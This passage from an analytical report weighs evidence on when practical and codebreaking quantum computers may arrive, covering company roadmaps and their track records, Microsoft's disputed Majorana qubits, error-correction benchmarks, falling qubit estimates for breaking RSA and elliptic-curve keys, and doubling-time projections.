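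Deadlines for replacing digital signatures are more informative than deadlines for replacing encryption. Signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A spy generally gains nothing by storing them, because a forger needs a working quantum computer while the old signatures are still trusted. Some devices, such as satellites and car components, are hard to update and need new signatures many years ahead. For most other systems, a firm that hurries to replace its signatures is worried about a machine arriving fairly soon.

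Google's 2029 target, announced in March 2026, is therefore the most interesting in the table. Google raised the priority of signatures and other forms of authentication, and attributed the date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction and to lower estimates of what an attack would require. Google has its own quantum laboratory, so it may know more than it has published. Its managers evidently think a codebreaking machine in the early 2030s is likely enough to prepare for, though that could mean a chance of only a few percent.

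In April, Cloudflare set the same year as the deadline for its own migration, including authentication. It has no quantum hardware programme, so it gains nothing from making quantum computers seem close. But it relied partly on Google's new findings, so treating the two deadlines as independent evidence would count some of the same research twice.

Companies also follow government deadlines. The US National Security Agency requires new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027, so a supplier that wants those contracts has to adopt the methods whatever it thinks of quantum computers. Microsoft's 2033 target, two years ahead of the 2035 date that several governments chose, may simply reflect the need to have products ready before customers must use them.

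A firm may even bring its deadline forward for reasons unrelated to quantum hardware. For example, if mathematicians found a weakness in today's cryptography that ordinary computers could exploit, companies would have to replace it sooner. A forecaster should therefore look for a stated technical reason before treating a new date as evidence about quantum hardware.

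## Judging company roadmaps and executives' forecasts

Most quantum computing firms publish a roadmap, a list of the machines they plan to build, with dates. A roadmap is weaker evidence than a half-finished building because changing it costs a firm almost nothing. IBM's announcements usually include a notice that its plans may change and represent "goals and objectives only". But roadmaps contain most of the dates that firms give, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

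### Current targets

IBM has the most detailed roadmap. Google, Amazon and Quantinuum have said less. Their entries below come from *Quantum Computing Roadmaps* (Swayne, 2025), a survey from May 2025, so their plans may have changed since. IonQ published its target in June 2025. Microsoft announced its date in June 2026, according to *Microsoft's upgraded Majorana quantum computing chip fizzles with physicists* (Howlett, 2026).

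| Firm | Target | Date | Milestone it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Starling: 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | 2029 | Early fault-tolerant machine |
| IBM | Blue Jay: 2,000 logical qubits, 1 billion operations | 2033 or later | Practical machine for a few uses, if it is cheap enough to run |
| Google | A useful, error-corrected computer | 2029 | Early fault-tolerant machine; practical only if "useful" means worth its cost |
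| Microsoft | "Scalable, practical quantum computing" | 2029 | Practical machine, going by the wording |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, a fully fault-tolerant computer | 2030 | Early fault-tolerant machine |
| IonQ | 2 million physical qubits | 2030 | Practical machine, and probably a codebreaking one |
| PsiQuantum | A very large machine in Brisbane | End of 2027, when it signed the deal | Practical machine |
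| Amazon | No complete machine announced | None | None |

Starling's place in the table is based on IBM's own figures. IBM (2025) wrote that machines running "hundreds of millions to billions of operations" could save time and money in drug development, chemistry and optimization. IBM also said Starling would be powerful enough for these problems, but Starling's 100 million operations fall just below that range.

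Blue Jay might also be able to break some codes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, estimates that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough to forge the signatures that protect Bitcoin. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and takes several simpler operations, so the whole attack would take roughly a billion of them. But IBM's date for Blue Jay has become a little vaguer, changing from "by 2033" in 2023 to "2033+" in its current roadmap.

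IonQ's target is the most ambitious in the table. Its newest machine had about 100 physical qubits in 2025, so reaching 2 million by 2030 means doubling the number roughly every four months for five years.

Five of the firms give 2029 or 2030. Their roadmaps aren't really independent, though Swayne treats them as if they were and takes their agreement as a sign that the industry is confident. The firms compete for the same customers, engineers and government programmes, and a firm that announced a machine for 2036 would have trouble recruiting against a rival that promised one for 2029. They also read the same papers on error correction, so a mistaken assumption that many of them share could make them all late.

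IBM's roadmap is more useful than the others because it has intermediate steps that outsiders can check. The Quantum Insider's *Engineering Fault Tolerance* (2025) lists them:

- **Loon (2025)** tests the long-range connections between qubits that IBM's error-correcting code needs.
- **Kookaburra (2026)** combines memory and logic in one fault-tolerant module.
- **Cockatoo (2027)** links modules together.
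- **A demonstration in 2028** supplies several modules with "magic states", specially prepared states that the machine uses up in performing the operations that are hardest to protect from errors.
- **Starling (2029)** puts everything together at full size.

If IBM had a 90 percent chance of completing each of the last four steps on time, and the chances were independent, it would have a 66 percent chance of completing all four on time. At 80 percent each, the chance would be 41 percent. These estimates are a little too pessimistic, since a team can start one step before finishing the previous one and make up lost time. Still, someone who finds every step plausible can reasonably doubt the final date.

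### How past promises turned out

Firms make promises about components, such as how many qubits a chip will have, and about useful results, such as when customers will benefit. The table scores some well-known examples of both.

| Promise | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020: chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Component | Kept all three |
| IBM, 2020: the 2023 chip will do some business calculations faster and more cheaply | Useful result | Missed |
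| IBM, 2022: a system with more than 4,000 qubits in 2025 | Component | Dropped |
| IBM, 2023: circuits of 5,000 gates in 2024 | Component | Kept |
| Rigetti, 2018: 128 qubits within a year | Component | Missed; its best system had 84 at the end of 2024 |
| Rigetti, 2024: 36 qubits by mid-2025 and over 100 by the end of the year | Component | Kept the first, more or less; the second slipped into 2026 |
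| IonQ, 2020: a score of 64 in 2025 on "algorithmic qubits", its own measure | Component | Kept |
| IonQ, 2020: broad quantum advantage by 2025 | Useful result | Missed |
| Microsoft, 2018: a commercial quantum computer within five years | Useful result | Missed |
| PsiQuantum, 2020: a useful machine in a handful of years | Useful result | Not there after six years |

If each chip is counted separately, the firms kept six of nine promises about components and none of four about useful results. These promises aren't a random sample, since people remember bold promises better than dull ones, and three of the six successes come from a single IBM plan. A fuller count would probably change the fractions, but it's unlikely to show that firms kept a larger share of their promises about useful results than about components. No firm has yet delivered a practical machine, so every promise to deliver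 one by a date that has now passed has failed.

IBM's 2020 plan shows how a company's roadmap can differ from an executive's forecast. IBM (2020) said that Condor, its planned 1,121-qubit chip, would be complex enough to "explore potential Quantum Advantages". Dario Gil, then its research director, went further in an interview with *Fortune*. According to Hackett (2020), in *IBM plans a huge leap in superfast quantum computing by 2023*, Gil believed that Condor would mark the point when businesses could do certain computations more quickly, cheaply and efficiently than on an ordinary computer.

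IBM announced Condor in December 2023, on time and with the planned number of qubits. But IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023) described its performance as comparable to that of the previous year's 433-qubit chip. More qubits are of little use if errors spoil the calculation before it can involve them all. At the same event, IBM introduced Heron, which had only 133 qubits but performed three to five times better than the 127-qubit chip of 2021. IBM based its later hardware on Heron. Its 2026 chip, Nighthawk, has 120 qubits, fewer than the 2021 chip.

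IBM was probably right to change direction. A reader who judged the company only by its qubit counts would have been wrongly impressed in 2023 and wrongly alarmed in 2026.

The change also explains why IBM dropped the 4,000-qubit system it announced in 2022 (DQ India's *IBM plans to deliver 4000 qubit system*). By the end of 2023, IBM was counting gates instead of qubits. Swayne still listed the old target in May 2025, so people who rely on summaries of roadmaps can go more than a year without learning of a cancellation. IBM has also dropped its goal of a million qubits by 2030, which Hackett also reported. This isn't necessarily a failure, because IBM now uses an error-correcting code that needs far fewer physical qubits for each logical one.

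A firm has a lot of control over whether it keeps a promise about components, because it picks the measure and its engineers can reach a qubit count by accepting lower quality. Whether a quantum computer is useful also depends on people outside the firm, including the programmers who keep improving classical methods and the customers who decide what an answer is worth. Meeting component targets should therefore raise confidence in Starling more than in a practical machine.

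In 2023, IBM set a 2029 date for Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates. It has at least kept that date and those specifications for three years, while rearranging the steps before it. However, the hardest of those steps are still ahead, and it is easy to leave a date unchanged when it was set six years in advance.

### IBM's forecast of quantum advantage in 2026

IBM has also forecast a milestone between building a component and producing a useful result. In November 2025 it said the wider research community would confirm the first cases of quantum advantage by the end of 2026. On July 30, 2026, it announced three demonstrations, and IBM (2026) quoted its research director, Jay Gambetta, as saying "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". By November, according to Vellante, people generally accepted that IBM had met the goal.

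The best of the three results took about 15 minutes on an IBM machine. Ivezic explains in PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era"* (2026) that the machine ran the circuit about 3.5 million times, and the team kept only the 2,051 runs in which its checks found no errors, or about one in 1,700. From those runs, the team showed with 95 percent confidence, under stated assumptions about the noise, that the machine's output state had a fidelity of at least 0.284, where 1 would be a perfect match with the intended state. This is a real advance because earlier experiments of this kind had no comparable guarantee.

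The other two results are less certain because classical methods disagree on them. The researchers argued that the quantum answer deserved more trust. At the time of the announcement, the public website that tracks such claims, which IBM helped to set up, still listed all three as candidates that needed more testing. In November 2025, IBM had set confirmation by the wider community as the standard for its forecast. By that standard, the forecast has probably come true, though this is still open to dispute.

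It was also a fairly easy forecast. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a July 2026 reply to Hagar, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that sampling experiments had clearly beaten classical computers about two years earlier. Hagar thinks most claims of quantum advantage have collapsed, but accepts that nobody has reproduced the samples from those experiments. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) describes polling two audiences, mostly of physicists, and expecting nearly everyone to say yes, but fewer than half did.

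More importantly, IBM's forecast came true partly because the meaning of "quantum advantage" had changed. In 2020 Gil used the phrase to mean that businesses would get some calculations done faster and more cheaply. In 2026 IBM used it to mean a computation that leading classical methods can't reproduce, with some reason to trust the answer. By Gil's definition, IBM still hasn't achieved quantum advantage, three years after the date he gave. PostQuantum notes that none of the three papers shows a commercially useful speedup, and Aaronson, who is far more enthusiastic about the field than Hagar, agrees that commercial usefulness "simply isn't there yet at all".

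Later research can also weaken claims of this kind. D-Wave, which makes a specialised type of quantum computer called an annealer, announced in March 2025 that it had beaten classical computers at simulating disordered magnets. In August 2026, *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026) reported that a classical method was more accurate than a quantum annealer on some problems of that type.

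### Microsoft's Majorana chips

Microsoft has promised a practical machine by 2029 using a type of qubit that many physicists doubt it has ever made.

In theory, electrons in a very cold superconducting wire can act together as if they were a single particle, called a Majorana quasiparticle. A *topological* qubit would store information across several of these, so noise in any one place could not easily corrupt it. Such qubits might need much less error correction than other kinds, and Microsoft says it could eventually fit millions on a chip. But ordinary flaws in the wire can produce signals very similar to those of Majorana quasiparticles.

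In 2018 a team in Delft led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who then worked for Microsoft, published a paper in *Nature* with what looked like strong evidence of Majorana quasiparticles. At about the same time, Microsoft executives began talking of a commercial quantum computer within five years. Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, two physicists who had asked for the full data, found that the paper left out measurements that undermined its conclusion. The team retracted it in 2021. Outside experts who investigated found no sign of deliberate fraud and thought the researchers had fooled themselves.

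Microsoft kept working on topological qubits and in February 2025 announced Majorana 1, which it called the first chip to use them. It said that useful machines were years rather than decades away. *Nature* published a paper on how Microsoft took measurements from such a device, but the journal's editors added a note that the results were not evidence of Majorana quasiparticles.

Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, then criticised the test that Microsoft uses to decide whether a device is in the right state. He argued that the same device could pass or fail depending on the range of data the researchers chose to analyse. Microsoft stood by the test and its results.

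On June 2, 2026, Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. Howlett reports that Microsoft says the new qubit lasts 20 seconds to a minute and that, citing "rapid progress", the company brought its target for practical quantum computing forward to 2029. Most superconducting qubits last less than a thousandth of a second, so this would be a huge improvement. The outside experts Howlett consulted said the technology did not work and never had. Legg pointed out that the data in Microsoft's preprint seemed to come from few cases.

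A long lifetime would not settle the argument by itself. A magnet on a hard disk can hold a 0 or a 1 for years, but a qubit must also preserve superpositions, which usually fail at a different rate. In 2025 Microsoft measured two lifetimes on its earlier device, one of about 12 milliseconds and another of about 15 microseconds, some 800 times shorter. The shorter one limits what the machine can compute. To persuade the sceptics, Microsoft would probably have to run a full set of operations on several qubits and show that the errors behave as the theory predicts.

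Microsoft's strongest reply is that it has reached the last stage of DARPA's evaluation, so DARPA's experts may have seen convincing data that Legg has not. But they are still testing the design. Even if Microsoft is right about the physics, its qubits are far behind other types. *Quantum computing on the verge* (Ball, 2025) reports that most researchers thought topological qubits would need a decade or more to catch up.

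A forecaster should therefore give Microsoft's 2029 date very little weight. The company has kept paying for this research through a retraction, a missed five-year forecast and years of public criticism. It can easily afford to and would gain a great deal if the critics were wrong, so its persistence is weak evidence that the device works.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies write more carefully in documents that shareholders can sue over, though American law gives them plenty of room for optimism. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a shareholder who sues a listed company over a failed forecast will usually lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholder can't prove that the person who made the forecast knew it was false. An executive who privately thinks a machine has a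 one-in-five chance of being ready in 2029 can therefore announce that date as a goal with little legal risk, as long as the company includes the warnings.

The legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Quantinuum had to be more careful in the prospectus for its 2026 offering than IonQ has to be in a conference presentation. IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave went public in 2021 and 2022 by merging with shell companies that were already listed. Companies that did this often showed investors revenue forecasts for several years ahead, which firms selling shares in the ordinary way rarely do. In 2024, regulators removed that protection for forecasts made in such mergers.

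IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave are more cautious in the "risk factors" sections of their annual reports than in their roadmaps. All three have warned that the market for quantum computing may develop more slowly than they expect, and that they may not reach their technical goals on time. IonQ has also told investors that it faces significant barriers to building the large machines its business depends on.

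Lawyers write these passages to be as broad as possible, because the company gets no protection from a warning it left out, so the warnings aren't confessions. They give no probabilities and hardly any dates. A company that expected a practical machine in 2029 would publish much the same list as one that expected it in 2045. Outsiders can learn more from changes in the wording. If IonQ removes a warning it has kept for five years, or adds one about a particular component, something has probably happened to prompt the change.

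The numbers in the filings are better evidence than the warnings. Large commitments that depend on an early machine, such as orders for parts, have to appear in a company's accounts. Executives also have to report sales of their own shares. They sell for many reasons, such as paying taxes, but it would be odd for someone sure of a breakthrough in two years to sell nearly everything now.

### Jensen Huang's twenty years

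Executives also make forecasts off the cuff, and investors sometimes take them very seriously. When an analyst asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia about quantum computing in January 2025, he replied that 15 years would probably be early for "very useful" machines, that 30 would probably be late, and that many people would believe 20. The next day, shares fell by about 45 percent at Rigetti, 39 percent at IonQ and about 36 percent at D-Wave. Ball notes that quantum shares had recovered somewhat by October.

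Huang, whose company makes chips for AI rather than quantum computers, was giving a rough impression of what people in the field believed, and he announced no new measurement. If his remark could remove more than a third of these companies' value in a day, investors can't have had much information of their own about when practical machines would arrive.

Two months later, Huang invited quantum executives to an Nvidia conference and joked that they had come to explain why he was wrong. In June 2025 he said in Paris that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and that the machines would be able to help with some interesting problems in the coming years. This is compatible with his earlier statement, though news reports treated it as a reversal. A quantum computer could help with some interesting problems in 2030 even if very useful machines might not exist until 2045.

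Huang's interests had changed as well. Nvidia was selling equipment to quantum laboratories, and by September its venture arm had invested in Quantinuum and PsiQuantum. He may have changed his mind because of the evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell.

Other executives' forecasts have the same two problems: they are vague, and the executives have a stake in the answer. In early 2025 Google's Hartmut Neven expected commercial applications within five years, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected practically useful machines in five to ten. IBM's Arvind Krishna expects quantum computing to affect earnings in 2028 or 2029 but puts the really large payoff, about a trillion dollars of value, as late as the end of the 2030s, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *IBM(IBM.US)宣布进入"量子优势"时代* (2026). Quoting only the earlier date would make Krishna sound much more optimistic about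 the near term than he is.

A forecast from someone with nothing to sell has been more accurate so far. Ball recalls that in 2004 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, wrote that he would be amazed if the field produced anything technologically useful in ten or twenty years, or even longer. His forecast has held for twenty-two years. One good forecast doesn't prove much, and pessimists have been wrong too. Aaronson told Hackett in 2020 that events had gone against both the people who promised useful devices soon and those who called quantum computing a fantasy.

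### Publishing less as the goal gets closer

So far, firms have had good reasons to announce every success. But Babbush and colleagues argue that companies and governments will probably become less open about their research as they get closer to large, commercially viable machines, partly because a competitor could copy what they publish. Outsiders would then know less about the field at the stage when progress matters most.

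The paper is an example. Google's researchers used to publish their methods for breaking codes in full. This time they withheld the circuits, because a hostile government could one day use them, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets anyone check a claim without learning the secret behind it. Readers can use the proof to confirm that the team has a circuit of the stated size for the most computationally demanding step of the attack.

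Babbush and colleagues also warn against expecting steady progress that outsiders can follow. Many types of hardware are still competing, and one that looks stuck may advance quickly once its engineers solve a single problem, such as linking separate modules. They give the example of judging how close the danger is by the size of the codes that quantum computers can break. A firm that solved its scaling problems first might go from breaking a toy code to breaking a real one very quickly, and the public might not learn that such a machine existed until someone's bitcoins were stolen.

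If this is right, a lack of announcements becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some firm will have linked many fault-tolerant modules by the end of 2029, and the year ends without an announcement. If firms always announce this kind of result, the forecaster can be sure that no firm has achieved it. If they announce it only half the time, there is still about an 11 percent chance that one has.

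The argument applies much better to codebreaking than to ordinary business. A government would want to hide a codebreaking machine, but a firm would want to sell time on a practical one, and customers would ask for proof that it worked. Specialist firms also need good news to raise money, so IonQ, for example, is unlikely to withhold a result that would double its share price. Google and Microsoft can keep quiet for longer because their shareholders hardly notice their quantum programmes.

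Secrecy also lets a firm that misses a target hint that its best results are confidential, which outsiders cannot check. A forecaster who gives firms credit for progress they might be hiding could go on believing in a failed programme for years. It is safer to give credit only for results that someone outside the firm has examined, although this will sometimes mean learning of real progress late.

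## Measuring how far today's machines are from useful ones

Outsiders can check companies' dates against published experiments, which show what machines have already done. Six quantities matter most:

- **Physical qubits:** how many hardware qubits the machine has.
- **Physical error rate:** how often an operation on them fails. Gates that join two qubits usually fail most.
- **Logical qubits:** how many encoded qubits the machine can run at once.
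- **Logical error rate:** how often an encoded qubit fails, usually per gate or per cycle (one round of error checks).
- **Operations completed:** how long a calculation can get before errors probably spoil it.
- **Speed:** how many operations the machine completes per second.

Companies tend to advertise the number of physical qubits, but that number alone is a poor guide to how useful a machine is. In 2025 physicists at Caltech trapped 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, far more than any working quantum computer has, but they had not yet run gates between them.

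In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on four machines, using larger and larger random circuits. A circuit passed if at least 61 percent of the signal survived the noise. A two-qubit gate counts as two operations.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest circuit passed (operations) | Qubits in that circuit | Operations per second |
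|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |

H2-1 has about a third as many qubits as IBM's machine, but it passed with circuits more than six times as large. Its qubits are trapped ions, which it can move so that any two can interact. A superconducting qubit interacts only with its neighbours, so making distant ones interact takes extra gates. Gates on trapped ions also have low error rates. On Helios, a two-qubit gate typically fails about once in 1,250 tries, according to *Thermal state preparation with shallow quantum circuits* (2026). But Willow is about 66,000 times faster than Helios.

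Several of the test's designers work for Quantinuum, and random circuits suit machines like theirs. The surface code needs only neighbouring qubits to interact, so Google's layout should be less of a handicap once its machines correct errors.

These scores are lower than other published figures because the test is strict. Proctor and colleagues estimate that, with error mitigation and up to 10,000 times as many runs, Helios could manage about 20,000 operations, at a rate of one every three or four seconds.

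### Storing a logical qubit and computing with one

The simplest test of error correction is to store a logical qubit for several cycles and see whether it survives. Google did this on Willow with 101 physical qubits and got an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle, according to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026). By November 2025 it had reduced its best rate to 0.077 percent, or about one error in 1,300 cycles, according to *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025).

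Quantinuum has since done far better. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit on Helios using 13, 37 and then 73 physical qubits. The error rate fell from one in 1,800 cycles to one in 26,000 and then about one in 200,000. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high.

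Each enlargement of the error-correcting code cut Quantinuum's error rate by a factor of about 12, compared with 2.14 in Google's 101-qubit experiment. A higher factor means a useful machine needs far fewer physical qubits. Suppose each logical qubit may fail only once in a trillion cycles. If the factor of 12 held for larger codes, Quantinuum would need seven more enlargements and 661 physical qubits per logical qubit. At a factor of 2.14, Google would need 28 more enlargements and about 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google's hardware has improved since that experiment, and nobody has tested whether either factor holds at such sizes.

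A quantum computer has to run gates on logical qubits as well as store them, and some gates are much harder to run than others. Most error-correcting codes allow a set of fairly easy operations, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that uses only those. A useful quantum computer therefore also needs *hard operations*, such as T and Toffoli gates, which usually consume magic states.

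Lavasani and colleagues ran easy operations on pairs of logical qubits, but no hard ones. About one operation in 14,000 had an error, a rate about 14 times lower than for the same operations on bare ions. The team worked out the corrections after the experiment had finished, whereas a machine running hard operations has to do so during the calculation.

When Proctor and colleagues tested Helios with error-corrected logical qubits and hard operations, its score fell from 1,504 to 40. Those circuits contained no more than 20 hard operations. For general calculations, Helios did better without error correction. The team used a simple code, so the score should rise with the best available one. An error-corrected machine that beat every uncorrected one on this test would be much stronger evidence of progress than another storage record.

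IBM is at an earlier stage with logical qubits. In October 2026 it reported halving the error rate of a stored logical qubit on its Nighthawk r2 chip and using three logical qubits to teleport a state and a gate (*Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026)). Teleportation transfers a state or gate using entanglement. Google has also run gates and teleportation on logical qubits, using small codes with higher error rates.

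### Results that discard failed runs

Like IBM's sampling demonstration, most experiments with dozens of logical qubits discard the runs that fail error checks. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) encoded 94 logical qubits in 96 of Helios's ions. With only two spare ions, the code could detect an error but not correct it.

The same team also stored 48 logical qubits in a stronger code and saw no logical errors in thousands of runs, but kept only about 62 percent of the runs in each cycle. At that rate, a calculation lasting 20 cycles would survive about once in 14,000 tries. Dasu and colleagues say larger codes require discarding fewer runs. In a smaller experiment, a stronger code raised the share of runs kept per cycle from 94.5 to 97.2 percent.

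Discarding even a few runs can change the measured error rate a lot. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits with about one error per logical qubit every 22,000 cycles. Discarding the least certain 0.4 percent of runs cut the error rate to about a fifth. Both figures are legitimate, but only the first can be compared with results that keep every run.

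Groups working with neutral atoms, held in place by lasers, have also relied on discarding runs in which they detect errors. One experiment used up to 280 atoms to run circuits on 48 logical qubits, with 228 two-qubit gates and 48 hard operations. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) classifies it as error detection rather than correction. Infleqtion's September 2026 demonstration of 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms was also error detection, according to *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026). But a Harvard-led team using up to 448 atoms has corrected errors, roughly halving the error rate when it enlarged the code.

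| Experiment | Logical qubits | Hard operations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, storage, 2025 | 1 | None | Kept |
| Quantinuum, storage and easy gates, October 2026 | 1 stored, 2 with gates | None | Kept |
| Helios in Proctor and colleagues' test, 2026 | 4 | Up to 20 | Kept |
| Neutral atoms, error detection | 48 | 48 | Discarded |
| IBM, sampling, July 2026 | 70 | 468 | Discarded, leaving one run in 1,700 |

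IBM's sampling circuit has by far the most hard operations in the table, but it has become less impressive since July. Researchers soon used a classical computer to calculate the exact probability of every sample from the first circuit of this type, which had 70 qubits in a line (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026)). That circuit is probably no longer good evidence of quantum advantage.

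### What scientists would need

*Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the US Department of Energy would need for its research. It estimates that scientifically relevant calculations need 100 to 1,000 logical qubits and 100,000 to 1 billion hard operations. It reports that today's best machines can perform about 5,000 operations on about 100 physical qubits.

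For example, simulating a model of high-temperature superconductors that is too large for classical computers would take 200–300 logical qubits and about 100 million hard operations. Simulating FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia from nitrogen, would take about 1,000 logical qubits and at least 100 million hard operations. Some estimates for chemistry problems of this kind exceed a trillion hard operations.

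The low end of the range often comes from a cruder version of the problem. For example, a simplified simulation of the strong nuclear force on a 10-by-10 grid needs 100 logical qubits and 3.2 million hard operations, while a more faithful simulation on the same grid needs 500 logical qubits and 470 billion hard operations.

The blueprint also projects what the best machine might be able to do each year:

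| Year | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–10 | 10,000 of any kind |
| 2027 | 5–50 | 1,000–10,000 hard |
| 2028 | 25–100 | 10,000–100,000 hard |
| 2029 | 60–200 | 100,000–10 million hard |
| 2031–33 | 1,000–2,000 | 1 billion–1 trillion hard |

The 2026 entry looks about right, since Quantinuum's error rate would allow roughly 14,000 easy operations on two logical qubits. The 2027 entry is more demanding, and even its lower end is 50 times the number of hard operations in Proctor and colleagues' error-corrected circuits. The steepest rise comes after 2029, when the number of hard operations would have to grow at least a hundredfold in two to four years.

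Bennink and colleagues call these "moderately optimistic best-guess estimates" and base them partly on company roadmaps, so the dates are not an independent check on those roadmaps. Most of the team also work at national laboratories, which would benefit if the department bought the machines.

A machine that met the 2028 projection might still not be practical. The blueprint acknowledges that nobody knows whether a machine that could run up to 100,000 hard operations on 100 logical qubits would solve a useful scientific problem. It estimates that running a billion hard operations on at least 1,000 logical qubits would require at least 100,000 good physical qubits.

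### The falling cost of breaking codes

Estimates of the qubits needed for codebreaking have fallen much faster than hardware has grown. In 2012 researchers thought breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and in 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, reduced it to under a million with the same hardware assumptions. He saved qubits partly by storing idle logical qubits more densely and partly by accepting a slower calculation, which would take just under a week instead of eight hours.

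In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million, for a light-based machine. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, which makes them easier for a quantum computer to break.

Other estimates are lower still because they assume more capable hardware. The Pinnacle design would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic estimated in 2026 that about 10,000 neutral atoms could be enough to run Shor's algorithm against cryptography now in use. They expected a machine with about 26,000 atoms to break an elliptic-curve key in a few days.

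| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Error rate | Connections | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 0.1% | Four neighbours | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | 0.1% | Four neighbours | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 0.1% | Four neighbours | 18–23 minutes |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | Ten qubits, some far apart | Nearly a month |
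| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | Elliptic curve | About 10,000–26,000 | About 0.1% | Movable atoms, any pair | A few days at 26,000; longer with fewer |

The first and last rows of the table describe different codes, hardware and running times, so the 2,000-fold difference between them should not be read as an improvement on one problem. Babbush and colleagues point out that nobody has built a superconducting chip with the connections that Pinnacle needs, and that its codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. They think half a million qubits with simple connections would probably be easier to build. Google makes chips of that kind, so Babbush and colleagues are not neutral, but their argument is reasonable.

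Neutral atoms already have flexible connections, but their operations are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those of superconducting qubits. A superconducting machine would use about 25,000 of its qubits to make magic states if it were to break a Bitcoin key in about nine minutes. A machine with cycles 100 times as long would need 2.5 million qubits for this step alone to break the key in the same time.

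In *Brace for impact*, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) published a series of practice problems, from 6-bit elliptic-curve keys to Bitcoin's 256-bit keys. They reported that no group had yet run the whole quantum algorithm on a curve of this type, even a tiny one.

### Converting the gap into years

A simple way to estimate the remaining time is to divide the qubits required by the qubits demonstrated and count the doublings:

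years = log₂(required ÷ demonstrated) × doubling time

Broad scientific use would take 100,000 physical qubits, according to the Department of Energy blueprint. That is about 1,000 times the 98 on Helios, or ten doublings. If the number of good qubits doubles every year, a machine of that size would arrive in late 2036. If it doubles every 2.5 years, the machine would arrive in late 2051. Reaching that size by the end of 2031 would require doubling the number every six months.

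| Goal | Required ÷ demonstrated | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific use | 100,000 ÷ 98 | 10.0 | Late 2036 | Late 2051 |
| Elliptic curves, superconducting | 500,000 ÷ 105 | 12.2 | Early 2039 | Mid-2057 |
| Elliptic curves, neutral atoms | 10,000 ÷ 448 | 4.5 | Mid-2031 | Early 2038 |

Only one of the six dates is near-term, and it is for a slow codebreaking machine that might have no commercial use. That date also depends on the lowest estimate in the literature being right.

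There is no reliable way to choose the doubling time, because a firm's qubit counts can fall, as IBM's have. A better measure is the size of the largest calculation a machine can complete. Proctor and colleagues found that this size had doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years for IBM's. They estimate that breaking RSA-2048 or simulating FeMoco would require calculations about 100,000 times larger than today's machines can complete. If past trends continued, machines would reach that size between 2050 and 2070.

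Those trends come from machines that mostly do not correct errors, and Proctor and colleagues expect progress on such machines to level off. Error-corrected machines could improve much faster. For machines to solve such problems in the early 2030s, as some roadmaps project, progress would have to be about four times as fast as it has been.

Better algorithms could also shorten the wait. The estimate for RSA-2048 fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, halving about every 1.4 years. If the requirement for science fell as fast while qubit numbers doubled every 2.5 years, machines would meet it in about nine years instead of 25. But by then the requirement would be about 1,200 physical qubits for 1,000 logical ones, which leaves almost nothing for error correction. A single tenfold reduction is more plausible, and would bring the date forward by three to eight years.

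### What the calculation leaves out

Counting doublings treats 100,000 qubits as 1,000 copies of a 100-qubit machine, but a large machine has problems that a small one does not.

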